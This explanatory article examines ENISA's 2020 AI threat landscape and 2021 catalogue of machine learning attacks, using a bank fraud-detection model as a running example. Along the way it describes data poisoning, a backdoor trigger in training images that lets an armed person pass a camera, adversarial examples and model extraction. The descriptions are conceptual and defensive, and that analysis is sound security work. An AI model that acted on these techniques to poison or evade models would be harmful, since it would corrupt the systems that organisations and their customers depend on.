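# ENISA's AI threat landscape (2020) and its catalog of machine learning attacks and controls (2021)

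## ENISA, its two reports and the terms they use

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) advises governments, EU institutions and companies on how to protect computer systems and their users. It was founded in 2004 and is based in Chalandri, a suburb of Athens. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, published on 15 December 2020 with the subtitle "Threat Landscape for Artificial Intelligence", describes what needs protecting in an AI system, and what could harm it, at each stage of the system's life. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, published on 14 December 2021, is narrower. It lists attacks on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data, along with the weaknesses that let those attacks succeed and 37 measures against them.

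### An adviser without powers of enforcement

The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), a regulation, gave ENISA its present mandate and made it permanent, as the UK government noted in *EU regulation on ENISA and Cyber Security Certification* (2019). The articles on ENISA's tasks mostly use verbs such as "assist", "advise" and "contribute". The agency helps member states apply EU cybersecurity law, runs the secretariat for the network of national incident-response teams and organises a large exercise every two years. It also drafts certification schemes, which are sets of common rules for assessing the security of a product or service. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to adopt them. The listed tasks give ENISA no power to license an AI system, take one off the market or fine its maker.

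The same act gives ENISA the job of analysing emerging technologies and long-term trends in cyber threats, and the two AI reports are part of this work. Both carry a notice at the front that the text is for information only and may not reflect the state of the art. A company that ignores every recommendation breaks no rule by that alone, but it may well be breaking a different one. ENISA points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, makes it unlawful to process personal data without appropriate security, and anyone who trains a model on medical records is processing personal data.

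In July, ENISA (2026) set out its view of the newest and most capable AI models. It again offered recommendations to national authorities, policymakers and defenders, for information only.

"Threat landscape" is a term ENISA uses regularly, best known from its annual general survey. According to Wahl's *Annual Report on Cyber Threat Landscape* (2020), the October 2020 edition assessed the most serious cyber threats that the EU had faced from the start of 2019 to April 2020. The AI landscape appeared two months later and uses the same method, in which analysts first identify the critical things to protect and then assess what threatens them. ENISA describes the result as a combination of assets, threats and threat actors, who are the potential attackers and range from criminals and disgruntled employees to states and business rivals. The report describes what could happen to an AI system but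 contains no ranking and no statistics on how often incidents occur.

### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities and controls

Both reports rely mainly on four terms: asset, threat, vulnerability and control. Suppose someone leaves a bicycle outside a railway station every morning. The bicycle is the asset, which ENISA defines as anything that has value to a person or organisation and therefore requires protection. Theft is a threat. The vulnerability is the owner's thin cable lock, which a pair of pliers can cut. A hardened steel lock or a space in a guarded bicycle park would be a control. A threat doesn't have to be deliberate. Rain will rust the chain, and the vulnerability is then the lack of a roof.

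The 2020 report takes its idea of risk from ISO 27005, an international standard on managing information-security risks. In ENISA's words, risks emerge when "threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". All of these have to come together. A bicycle, for example, is at risk of theft only if there are thieves around and it is poorly secured. Its owner can do little about the number of thieves but can fit a better lock, and controls often address the vulnerability for the same reason.

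In an AI system, the asset might be a collection of training images. The threat might be that someone slips falsified images into it, an attack called poisoning. The vulnerability might be that the developers download images from the internet without checking where they come from, and checking the sources would be a control.

Security specialists usually classify harm by which of three properties an attack or accident damages. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read a piece of information. Integrity means that information and systems stay accurate and complete, without unauthorised changes. Availability means that they work when authorised people need them. A hospital loses confidentiality if its patient records leak, integrity if someone alters a blood group in them, and availability if the server crashes during a shift.

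ENISA considers how threats affect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and derives ten further properties from these three, including authenticity, robustness, safety, explainability and accountability. Its rule for safety, for instance, is that damage to integrity or availability may endanger it. Integrity figures in all ten rules, availability in six and confidentiality in five, so tampering has the widest consequences under this scheme. The scheme suits some properties, such as explainability, less well than others. ENISA's rule is that explainability may suffer when any of the first three properties is damaged, but a large neural network can be impossible to explain even when all three are intact.

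### What a machine learning model is

ENISA defines machine learning as a machine's ability to work out from data how to do a task, when no programmer has written explicit instructions for it. The learning produces a model, which is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a result, such as the name of the person in it. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

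Take a model that estimates the price of a flat from its floor area. The simplest version multiplies the area *x* by a single parameter *w*, so that the estimate is *wx*. Suppose *w* starts at 2 and the training data include a flat of 80 square metres that sold for €240,000. In thousands of euros, the model's estimate is 2 × 80 = 160, which is 80 too low. The training program turns this miss into a penalty, here the squared error (*wx* − *y*)², where *y* is the true price. It then computes how the penalty changes with *w*. That is the derivative, 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), which comes to −12,800. The minus sign means that a larger *w* would shrink the penalty, so the program moves *w* a small step that way:

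*w* ← *w* − η · 2*x*(*wx* − *y*)

With a step size η of 0.00001, *w* rises from 2 to 2.128 and the estimate from 160 to about 170. After many rounds over many flats, *w* settles near a value that fits the data as a whole. This procedure is called gradient descent, and ENISA notes that most training algorithms that reduce a model's error are based on it. A neural network that recognises faces differs from the flat-price model mainly in scale and in the shape of the function. It may have many millions of parameters, and training adjusts all of them the same way.

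After training, the operator usually freezes the model's parameters and runs it on new inputs, which is called inference. An attacker can corrupt the data the model learns from or manipulate the inputs it receives during inference. Ordinary software offers some protection that a model lacks, because a programmer can read the code line by line to look for a fault. Nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network, and its parameters look like noise to a human reader.

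The flat-price model is a case of supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a label giving the right answer, here the sale price. The task is called regression if the label is a number and classification if it is a category, such as "cat" or "dog". In unsupervised learning there are no labels, and the program looks for structure in the data. It might sort a shop's customers into groups with similar habits, or condense a hundred measurements per customer into five. In reinforcement learning the program acts in an environment such as a game, receives rewards for good results, and finds by trial and error the behaviour that brings the most reward.

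The type of learning a developer uses affects which attacks are possible. For example, an attacker can corrupt labels only if the data is labelled. ENISA notes that classification, as the most common type, has many more documented vulnerabilities than the others, and that research on defences also leans towards supervised learning. The 2021 report therefore focuses more on supervised learning as well.

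### How the reports came about

In its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence of 19 February 2020, the European Commission argued that the EU might need a new law on AI, and described where existing law on product safety and liability fell short. One gap was that AI in products could bring dangers, including cyber threats, that the law did not explicitly address. To gather evidence on such dangers, the Commission suggested using ENISA's experience "for assessing the AI threat landscape". ENISA had also included AI security in its 2020 work programme, and names both documents as the reasons for its report.

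ENISA then set up an ad hoc working group of outside experts, as the Cybersecurity Act allows its executive director to do. At the launch, ENISA asked the group to advise it on AI cybersecurity, help it develop an AI threat landscape, and support it in writing guidelines in proportion to the risks. Four of the 15 members came from public authorities, including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Italian data protection authority, and three came from universities in Milan, Piraeus and Porto. Six worked for companies: Airbus, Mastercard, the insurer AXA, the security firm S2 Grupo and two telecoms operators. The other two came from a trade association and a think tank. No company whose main business was building machine learning models had a seat of its own. The 2020 report also lists six observers, including Europol, the European Defence Agency and the standards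 body ETSI, although the launch announcement mentioned seven.

ENISA's staff edited both reports and the group commented on the drafts. For the 2020 report, ENISA and the group studied specifications, white papers and research, without evaluating the assumptions in them, according to a footnote. For the 2021 report, ENISA collected more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and interviewed members of the group. It did not attack any system or test any defence itself. It warned in 2021 that the controls specific to machine learning lacked in-depth validation and that there was no standard for implementing them.

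### What ENISA chose to cover

People can protect AI systems from attack, use AI to defend other systems, or use AI to attack. ENISA covered only the protection of AI systems, arguing that nobody can rely on AI for security work until the AI itself is secure. It concentrated on machine learning because most current AI systems and most of the progress were in that branch, and it promised to cover other branches later.

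ENISA also did not write for a particular sector. A list that covers both self-driving cars and insurance price calculators cannot give the likelihood or impact of any one threat, so ENISA left those estimates to future studies of single sectors. It left out ethics because the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had already written ethics guidelines. It also left out advice on complying with the GDPR, although the 2020 report has two pages on why security matters to data protection. For cloud services, communication networks and sensors, ENISA mostly refers readers to its other threat landscapes.

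In a footnote, ENISA further restricts the 2020 report by treating the data sources for AI as protected and secure. This is hard to reconcile with the report's introduction, which lists data poisoning among the dangers to AI, because an insecure data source is one obvious way to poison a model. In the 2021 report, ENISA drops this assumption and counts the use of uncontrolled data as a vulnerability.

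### From the first report to the second

The 2020 report begins with a model of the AI lifecycle, the steps from setting a business goal to maintaining a system in use. It then sorts the assets into six categories and describes 74 threats in eight categories, ranging from malicious attacks to natural disasters and lawsuits. Annexes describe each asset and threat and assign them to lifecycle stages. ENISA followed a five-step method: deciding which security properties the system should have, mapping the system, identifying the assets, identifying the threats, and determining whether the system is vulnerable to them. It put off most of the fifth step, saying that vulnerabilities depend on the particular use, although listing vulnerabilities is one of the report's stated objectives. It left controls to a future "AI toolbox", and on the day of publication it promised that mitigation controls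 and guidelines would follow.

In its 2021 follow-up report, ENISA sorted 40 commonly used algorithms by type of learning, type of data and field of use. Starting from the 2020 threats and adding to them from the research literature, it identified six main threats and seven sub-threats. It also added what the 2020 report lacked by linking these threats to vulnerabilities, and the vulnerabilities to 37 controls, some of them ordinary security measures and others specific to machine learning.

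The two lists do not match entry by entry. The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* traces the second study to a finding of the first, that algorithms need to withstand data manipulation, poisoning and other deliberate attacks on the learning process. ENISA therefore limited the second study to threats against machine learning and left out those against the supporting infrastructure. For example, a flood in a data centre falls under disasters in the 2020 report but has no entry of its own in the 2021 one. An organisation that wants controls for all 74 threats in the 2020 report has to find some of them elsewhere.

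## The 2020 lifecycle model and inventory of assets

ENISA based its 2020 asset inventory on a model of the AI lifecycle, so that everyone involved would have a shared understanding of a system's parts and each part could have an owner. The model is generic and has twelve stages. ENISA accepts that real projects may skip stages or return to earlier ones in ways the model doesn't show.

### From a card payment to a fraud score

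An invented example can illustrate the stages of ENISA's lifecycle model. A bank wants software that detects fraudulent card payments. Its archive includes a €900 payment to an online electronics shop abroad, which the cardholder later reported as fraud.

Business goal definition starts with the bank's problem and its measures of success. The team turns the problem into a question a model can answer, here, how likely a given payment is to be fraudulent. At the end, the bank has a stated purpose, a list of the data it needs and a type of model (a classifier).

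Data ingestion collects raw records from every source. Payments may be streamed, meaning they arrive as they happen, while fraud reports come in a nightly batch. The team combines the records into vectors, which are ordered lists of values, stores them with notes on what each field means, and decides who may see which data. ENISA points to a conflict between data owners, who keep records in separate compartments to protect privacy, and analysts, who need them combined.

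Data exploration produces statistics and charts from the stored records. An analyst separates numerical fields, such as the amount, from categorical ones, such as the type of shop, then looks for missing values and checks whether the amounts follow a familiar distribution. Exploration usually takes a lot of time, though a team that already knows its data well may skip it.

Pre-processing turns the records into clean numbers. The bank replaces the card number with a pseudonym and labels the €900 payment as fraud. It divides every amount by the largest one, €2,000, so €900 becomes 0.45. Each of the three types of shop (groceries, travel and electronics) gets its own position in the vector, so electronics becomes (0, 0, 1). The last digit is 1 if the shop is abroad. The payment is now (0.45, 0, 0, 1, 1). Because fraud is rare, the bank may also add slightly altered copies of known frauds, a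 technique called data augmentation.

Feature selection shortens these vectors by keeping only the most informative positions. If the digits for groceries and travel add little, the payment's vector becomes (0.45, 1, 1). With shorter vectors, training takes less computation and the model is easier to explain. Some deep learning systems, which use large neural networks, skip this stage.

Model selection takes the goal and the prepared data and yields an untrained model, along with a method for training it. The bank might choose logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

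*z* = *b* + *w*₁ · amount + *w*₂ · electronics + *w*₃ · abroad

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Model training adjusts *b* and the three weights until the errors on the labelled payments are small. The bank holds back perhaps a fifth of the payments from training and uses them to test the model. Suppose the trained model has *b* = −6 and weights of 4, 1.2 and 2.

Model tuning uses a separate set of payments, the validation set, to adjust the trained model's hyperparameters and produce a tuned model. Hyperparameters are settings that training cannot learn by itself, such as the batch size, which is how many payments the program processes at a time. One method, grid search, tries every combination, so testing five batch sizes and four step sizes takes 20 full training runs. ENISA acknowledges that most projects tune as part of training, but says it separated the two because they do different jobs.

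In transfer learning, the bank takes a model that somebody else has trained and trains it further on its own data. A small bank with few known frauds might adapt a larger bank's model. ENISA places this stage ninth, after tuning, although it says that transfer learning usually supplies the starting point for training.

Model deployment turns the finished model into software, firmware or hardware and connects it to live data. Suppose a new payment comes in with the same details as the archived one. The bank's program encodes it the same way, as (0.45, 1, 1), which gives *z* = −6 + 1.8 + 1.2 + 2 = −1 and a score of about 0.27. If the bank asks for confirmation for scores above 0.2, it sends the customer a message.

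During model maintenance, the bank compares live payments and their scores with the training data and with what happened afterwards. ENISA distinguishes a sudden change of concept, such as a new legal definition of fraud, from a slow drift. If inflation pushes up the price of ordinary purchases, for example, genuine payments will gradually score higher. The bank then either confirms that the model still works or retrains it on recent data. Monitoring the statistics of incoming data lets the bank retrain when it needs to instead of on a fixed schedule.

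In the business understanding stage, an organization uses the costs and results to judge whether the model is worth having. This is the last of the twelve stages listed, but ENISA wants an estimate before deployment and a check afterwards, so the stages are not a strict sequence.

ENISA also mentions disposal when it introduces the lifecycle, but no stage covers it. A bank that follows the lifecycle gets no prompt to delete old training records or retire a model safely. In June 2023 ENISA published a broader framework of good practices that covers a system from concept to decommissioning. The lifecycle in the 2021 report has ten stages, fewer than the 2020 one.

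### The 72 assets

ENISA describes the assets one by one in Annex A of the 2020 report, sorted into six categories.

| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, labelled data, validation data |
| Models | 11 | Training algorithms, hyperparameters, trained models |
| Actors | 8 | Data engineers, data brokers, end users |
| Processes | 13 | Data labelling, data storage, model tuning |
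| Environment and tools | 16 | Cloud, software libraries, processors |
| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, test cases, data governance policies |

ENISA gives no total for its asset inventory, but the entries add up to 72. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues reached the same number in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), when they built a diagram tool with one symbol for each ENISA asset.

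"Artefacts", the loosest category, holds the documents, settings and designs that a project needs or produces. One example is an access control list, which records who may read or change a file. Others are the value proposition, meaning the benefit that an organisation promises its customers, and the mean and variance of a dataset. Someone who altered the recorded mean could hide a drift in the bank's payments from the people checking for it.

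ENISA's definition of an asset includes people and processes. If the only engineer who understands how a bank encodes its payments resigns, the bank may find that knowledge harder to replace than a server. ENISA adds that developers' experience is key to security and that people can introduce bias unintentionally. A process can also fail without any damage to files or machines. If a manager tells staff to mark disputed payments as genuine, for example, the labels will be wrong.

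The eight actors are data engineers, data owners, data providers, cloud providers, model providers, end users, service consumers, and a single entry for data scientists, designers and developers. The list leaves out the outside suppliers of software libraries and specialised hardware, who are mentioned in the lifecycle chapter. It also leaves out the people who label data, although labelling is one of the 13 processes.

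The entry for cloud providers has a different problem. Most of it describes the dangers they bring, such as data breaches and insecure interfaces, and it hardly explains what there is to protect. A supplier can be both valuable and dangerous, but an inventory of assets should explain its value.

The people whose data a model processes have no clear place either. The cardholder in the example neither works with the fraud model nor chose to use it. ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), a worked case on forecasting electricity demand, does include households with smart meters, as "data providers" who take part indirectly.

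People with little background in security can work with ENISA's list. Von der Assen and colleagues asked seven people without cybersecurity knowledge to model the threats to a healthcare platform, using a tool built on the list. Four found every threat that a group of experts considered relevant. One of the four, a pharmacist, had trouble identifying the assets for lack of knowledge about how AI systems are built. The tool suggested threats automatically once a user had drawn the assets, so the result is better evidence for the usefulness of the list with supporting software than for that of a printed annex.

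### Entries that overlap

Five entries in the inventory overlap: "model parameters", "training parameters", "trained model", "tuned model" and "model". ENISA defines model parameters as variables inside the model whose values can be estimated from data, and training parameters as quantities that the learning process adjusts using training data. In the fraud model, both terms refer to the same four numbers (−6, 4, 1.2 and 2). These numbers also make up most of the trained model and, unless tuning changes them, most of the tuned model.

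Listing trained and tuned models separately is defensible, because a bank may keep both an early trained version and the final tuned one, and a thief could steal either. That reason doesn't justify separating the two kinds of parameters, or "evaluation data" and "testing data", which are both used to measure how well a trained model predicts.

The overlap matters because ENISA assigns lifecycle stages to each entry separately. It lists trained models under training and transfer learning, tuned models under tuning, and both kinds of parameters under stages no later than training. Only the general entry "model" extends to deployment and maintenance. A security officer who looks up "trained models" would therefore find nothing about the period when the bank is using one, which is when most outsiders can reach it.

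### How the assets map to stages

ENISA lists the lifecycle stages in which each asset matters, so a team about to start a stage can look up what it has to protect. Of the 72 assets, 43 belong to a single stage. Data scientists and developers appear at eleven stages, and computer processors are the only asset at all twelve.

The cloud, by contrast, appears at only three stages: ingestion, training and tuning. Yet in ENISA's summary of deployment, the organisation puts its model on "edge or cloud", where "edge" means a device close to the user. Another entry, "computational platforms", could fill this gap, since it covers whatever environment runs the software and extends to deployment. The treatment of communication networks is harder to defend. They appear only at ingestion, although the bank's fraud model needs one to score a live payment.

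The processes have similar gaps. ENISA assigned the entry for model selection, training and testing only to the selection stage, so no process is listed under training. Deployment has none either, because ENISA combined it with transfer learning in one entry and assigned that entry only to the transfer learning stage. These look like slips in a long table, and a reader who knows machine learning can easily correct them, but software that filters assets by stage will find no processes for training or deployment.

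A larger gap is the data that a model handles in use, since none of the ten data assets belongs to deployment or maintenance. The list leaves out the model's scores, even if a live payment counts as raw data because it passes through ingestion like any other record. Suppose a fraudster can see that the €900 payment scored 0.27. He tries €500 instead, the rescaled amount falls to 0.25, and the score drops to about 0.14, below the bank's limit of 0.2. The bank therefore has good reason to protect its scores.

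Later inventories include a model's inputs and outputs. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, reduce the assets of an AI system to eight types, including inputs, outputs and details about outputs, such as confidence scores. They list the details separately because many attacks depend on them. In its electricity case, *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI*, ENISA lists input and output data for each of the two models and notes that one day's prediction becomes part of the next day's input. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) has a category for the interfaces through which users reach a deployed model. The omission in Annex A extends to language models, whose prompts and answers have no entry of their own.

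### The assumption that data sources are secure

Data ingestion has the most assets of any stage, with 22, compared with 13 at deployment. It is also the stage most affected by ENISA's assumption, stated in a footnote, that data sources are secure.

Another footnote divides the sources into three groups. The first is data that a "trustful" operator reports about itself, such as a ship broadcasting its identity. The second is observations from "secure" systems such as cameras and radars, although ENISA adds that their integrity depends on factors such as range and weather. The third is registers and databases, among which ENISA includes Twitter, YouTube and Facebook. It is hard to see how a collection of social media posts is secure when anyone with an account can add to it.

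ENISA's threat list includes the compromise of data brokers and providers, who may pass on manipulated records by accident or on purpose. Many of its other entries also concern corrupted data. Perhaps ENISA only meant the report to deal with data from the moment an organisation receives it, but the threats involving brokers and providers begin before then.

For the bank, the assumption would hide a weakness. Its labels come from customers who report fraud. A criminal with several genuine accounts could teach the model the wrong patterns by reporting his own honest purchases as fraudulent, without breaking into any computer. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, instead wrote in a risk analysis for the 2025 AI summit in Paris that attacks are possible from the collection of raw data onwards. It counted data among the three pillars of the AI supply chain, along with computing capacity and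 models with their software libraries. It warned that the companies behind these pillars may differ considerably in how well they handle security.

### Why ENISA called the map unfinished

ENISA described asset mapping as an ongoing task that would need time to mature, mainly because AI is so varied. AI covers many techniques, organisations use them in very different settings, and neighbouring fields such as facial recognition and robotics add their own assets. The techniques also keep changing. ENISA said the supply chain made mapping harder too, because a single system may contain data, models and software from many suppliers.

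ENISA set out to identify the owners of the assets and the dependencies between them, using selected use cases. Annex A has columns for definitions and lifecycle stages but none for owners or dependencies, and the report doesn't work through any use cases. A bank can use the annex to find that its training data and model both need protection, but not who is responsible for them or what happens to the model if someone tampers with the data.

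Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel build their method around such dependencies. In their scheme, someone who can change the training data at will gains influence over the model, which is a weaker power than the ability to rewrite it. The model in turn affects every score and explanation it produces. Tracing these links lets a company reason about parts it cannot inspect. For example, a small bank that builds on a larger bank's fraud model will probably never see the payments used to train it. But it can write down what it assumes about how the larger bank protected those payments, and work out which of its own scores would be in doubt if that assumption were wrong.

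## The 2020 list of threats

Annex B of the 2020 report describes threats to AI systems, one per row, in eight categories. ENISA took the categories from its general taxonomy of threats to information technology. *ENISA Threat Taxonomy* (Marinos, 2016) describes that taxonomy as an internal aid that emerged between 2012 and 2015 for sorting threat information. It already included physical events that damage data or computers, which helps explain why the 2020 list includes earthquakes.

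| Category | What it covers | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity or abuse | Malicious acts meant to steal, alter or destroy something | 39 | Data poisoning |
| Unintentional damage | Harm that people cause by mistake | 19 | Misconfiguration of a system |
| Failures or malfunctions | Hardware or software that works badly or not at all | 15 | Failure of an outside provider |
| Legal | Legal action by third parties | 9 | Breach of a service contract |
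| Eavesdropping, interception or hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or taking over someone's communication | 5 | Data theft |
| Physical attacks | Destroying, stealing or gaining access to equipment | 5 | Sabotage |
| Outages | Unexpected loss or decline of a service | 2 | Network outage |
| Disasters | Sudden accidents and natural catastrophes | 2 | Earthquake, flood or fire |

Nefarious activity, interception and physical attacks together have 49 of the 96 rows, so attacks make up only about half of the list.

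The categories overlap because they classify threats by different criteria. "Nefarious" and "unintentional" describe intent, "physical attack" describes the method, and "outage" describes the result. A criminal who cuts a bank's data cable therefore fits under "nefarious", "physical attack" and "outage". ENISA acknowledges that some threats appear in more than one category, since the same event can happen by accident or on purpose.

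### Seven kinds of threat actor

ENISA describes seven kinds of threat actor. Cybercriminals want money, and might break into an AI chatbot to steal card details. Insiders are employees and contractors with access to an organisation's network, including those who corrupt a dataset by accident. States look for weaknesses in AI systems to harm other countries or gather intelligence. Terrorists might use hacked driverless cars as weapons. Hacktivists, who mostly have ideological motives, might attack an AI system for publicity. "Script kiddies" are unskilled people who run attack programs written by others. Competitors attack their rivals to gain market share.

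Annex B has no column for threat actors, so the bank can't look up which threats to expect from a competitor, for example. Many of its descriptions involve people such as data owners who hide records to protect business secrets, or end users who spoil a model with altered inputs. These people appear in the asset inventory but have no separate entry among the threat actors.

### How to read a row

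Each row of the list gives a threat's category, name and description, its potential impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the kinds of asset it affects. One threat in the nefarious category is "Backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets". A backdoor here is a hidden trigger that makes a model give the answer an attacker wants.

ENISA's example is a surveillance camera with software that classifies what it sees. An attacker adds an image to the training data that contains a certain pixel pattern and is labeled "policeman". The software learns to associate the pattern with the label. Later the attacker walks past the camera with a gun, wearing a T-shirt with the same pattern, and no alarm goes off. The potential impact is on integrity, because the attacker tampered with the data, while the camera keeps running as usual. The affected asset is "data".

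After reading this row, the bank might ask whether a fraudster could plant a similar trigger in its payment records, such as an unusual amount that is always labeled "genuine". The bank would need other sources to judge how likely that is or decide what to do about it.

The asset column is less helpful than the description. It gives only broad categories, so "data" could mean any of the ten data assets in Annex A. For "data poisoning" and "data tampering", ENISA lists processes, tools and models but not data, so a bank that selects the rows marked "data" would miss both. In some rows, the column gives the cause of the harm instead of the thing harmed. For "bias introduced by data owners", it lists only "actors", although the owners cause the bias and the model is harmed.

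### Rules for ten further properties

ENISA lists only confidentiality, integrity and availability in the rows, so readers have to use its rules to work out the effects on the ten other properties.

Some of the rules use "and" where ENISA probably means "or". Under one rule, trustworthiness may suffer "when integrity, confidentiality and availability are affected". Read literally, this would apply to at most seven rows, not including data poisoning. But ENISA's reason for the rule is that the system may be running on corrupted data or underperforming, and poisoning corrupts data. If we read "or" throughout, the rules produce the following pattern.

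| Further properties | May suffer from harm to | Rows concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, transparency, explainability, personal data protection | Any of the three | 96 |
| Robustness, safety | Integrity or availability | 86 |
| Authorization | Confidentiality or integrity | 76 |
| Authenticity, non-repudiation, accountability | Integrity | 60 |

The ten properties thus produce only four patterns. Trustworthiness, transparency, explainability and data protection are at risk in every row, so they can't help anyone choose between threats. Under these rules, for example, earthquakes and manipulated models both endanger explainability. Authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation (meaning that nobody can deny what they did) always occur together, and in this list they are equivalent to integrity. A hospital that cares most about safety would still have to consider 86 rows.

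ENISA's reasons for the rules are more useful than the rules themselves. ENISA describes three ways personal data protection can fail. Someone might combine several datasets about the same person and disclose private information. Biased data might lead an automated system to misclassify people and deny them a service. A breakdown in an important service might cut people off from their own data. A security officer who associates data protection only with leaks could learn from this explanation, but not from applying the rule to 96 rows.

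### 74 threats, 96 rows and 72 names

ENISA reports 74 threats, but Annex B has 96 rows with 72 different names, and the report doesn't explain the discrepancy. Eighteen of the names appear twice and three appear three times. The tool that von der Assen and colleagues built on the list contains 96 threat descriptions, the same as the number of rows.

At least six threats appear in two categories with the same description, word for word, but different impacts. Under nefarious activity, "label manipulation or weak labelling" affects integrity and availability. Under failures, it affects integrity and confidentiality, although nothing in the description suggests a leak. "Weak requirements analysis" affects only availability as a legal threat but all three properties as a failure. Both label entries describe adversaries, even the one listed under failures, so the difference between attacks and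 accidents doesn't explain their different impacts.

There are also different names for what is essentially one attack. At least four rows concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a model gets them wrong:

- "Adversarial examples"
- "Misclassification based on adversarial examples"
- "Transferability of adversarial attacks"
- "White-box, targeted or non-targeted"

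"White-box" normally means that the attacker knows how the model works inside, and "targeted" means that the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. An attack is transferable if an input made to fool one model also fools another. A single attack can combine these features. For example, a criminal might study a freely available image model, design a sticker that makes it mistake one face for another, and then use the sticker against an airport's system. All four rows describe this attack, and the threats they list together affect five of the six asset categories.

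Some of this repetition probably comes from how ENISA searched for threats. It considered the assets one by one and in groups and asked how each could fail, so an attack that involves several kinds of asset could easily get several entries. The description in the "misclassification" row, for instance, relates the threat first to actors and then to processes.

### Familiar words with unusual meanings

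The name of the "elevation of privilege" row comes from STRIDE, a Microsoft method that sorts threats into six types. The term normally means gaining rights one shouldn't have, as when a clerk who may only read files makes himself an administrator. *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* treats it as a violation of authorization.

ENISA, however, uses the term for exploiting a trained model to learn its parameters or to find out whether particular data were in its training set, neither of which requires a change in anyone's access rights. If a fraudster worked out the weights of the bank's model from its scores, a security officer would call it a leak. ENISA has other rows for such leaks, including "ML model confidentiality" and "model disclosure". More recent classifications use more specific names. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) compares its own list of attacks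 with a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, and both have an entry called "model extraction".

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), by Mauri and Ernesto Damiani, a member of ENISA's working group, offers a possible explanation. The paper adapts STRIDE to machine learning and redefines the properties it protects. In this version, authorization means that only authorised people can give a model inputs and receive its outputs. A thief who copies the parameters can run the model without permission, which would violate authorization in this sense. The paper lists elevation of privilege among the threats to model parameters and gives extraction as the known attack.

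Mauri and Damiani also define availability in an unusual way. They call a model available if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise. By that standard, unrepresentative training data can damage availability even if the server never stops. This would explain why ENISA gives availability as the only impact of "lack of sufficient representation in data", and why availability appears in 65 rows, more than integrity (60) or confidentiality (34). Some descriptions in Annex B recur almost word for word in Mauri and Damiani's paper, so the two works may well share these definitions. The 2020 report doesn't state them, however, so an IT manager who takes availability to mean that a system is up and running will find many of the entries baffling.

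Some rows contain vulnerabilities instead of threats. Weak encryption, for example, does no damage until somebody intercepts the data, so it is a vulnerability by ENISA's own definitions. The same applies to missing documentation and inadequate data checks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does the reverse and classifies poisoning and evasion as vulnerabilities. A company that combines lists from different sources has to check how each source defines the two terms.

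The legal category is also mixed. ENISA defines it as legal action to prohibit something or obtain compensation, but one of its nine rows covers corrupted data indexes, the lookup tables that speed up searches. That row's description mentions crashes, lack of storage space and attacks, but not law. Another row is "vendor lock-in", dependence on a single supplier with no realistic alternative. ENISA admits that this may not be a cybersecurity threat, but includes it because the lack of a backup might hamper operations.

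### Should one list cover both earthquakes and backdoors?

The main argument for such a broad list is that accidents and attacks harm the same assets. Whether a criminal labels honest payments as "fraud" on purpose or a tired employee does so by mistake, the bank's model learns the same error. A bank that considered only criminals would overlook the accidents. AI systems also depend on ordinary computers and networks. The European Commission says that they never function alone and face the same cyberattacks as other systems.

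There is some evidence that the less exotic problems are more common. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) concludes that academic researchers favour novel attacks, while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice. The paper presents its own taxonomy as unique in combining security, privacy, fairness and reliability. That gives too little credit to ENISA, whose 2020 list already had rows for biased data, privacy breaches and system failures.

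The list was broad enough in the healthcare test by von der Assen and colleagues. Four experts identified 44 threats to the platform, and the tool's database contained all of them. The experts had worked from published reports and papers, so the agreement is weaker evidence of the list's coverage than if they had started from scratch. Because the list was so broad, users also received many suggestions that the experts had not considered relevant.

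An analyst often can't tell which row of the list applies. The criminal who reports his own honest purchases as fraudulent to mislead the bank's model could fall under "data poisoning", "label manipulation or weak labelling", "manipulation of labelled data" or "compromising AI inference's correctness – data". The first two affect integrity and availability, and the others only integrity. A team that uses the annex to brainstorm loses little by considering the same danger four times. But if several banks pooled their incident records, they might file identical frauds under different rows, and the totals would reflect how the banks file incidents more than what criminals do.

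The list also doesn't show which threats to address first. ENISA gives an earthquake and a backdoor one row each, in the same format. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, compiled a list of similar length, with 78 risks, but according to Mauri and Damiani it also picked out the top ten. ENISA can argue that priorities depend on the sector, but a small company without a security team would probably have welcomed a provisional ranking.

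Treating accidents and attacks alike can also mislead people about defences, because a check that works well against mistakes can be nearly useless against a criminal, even when the asset and the kind of damage are the same. Suppose the bank has 100,000 labelled payments and checks a random sample of 200. If careless staff got 2% of the labels wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so the bank will almost certainly notice. If a criminal changed 50 carefully chosen labels, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 90%.

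ENISA could have kept the breadth and avoided much of the confusion by listing each event once, with its possible causes in a separate column. Wrong labels would then take up a single row, with criminals, careless staff and faulty software as causes, and the bank could check its defences against each cause. Microsoft's classification of machine learning failures, which Mauri and Damiani also discuss, already distinguished intentional failures from unintentional ones.

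## The attacks in the 2021 report and how they work

The 2021 report's list is much shorter than the 2020 one, with six threats and seven sub-threats that are special cases of them. Four rows on adversarial examples became one threat and one sub-threat. The 2021 report also drops the confusing name "elevation of privilege" and moves most of what it covered to "oracle". ENISA's definitions are paraphrased below.

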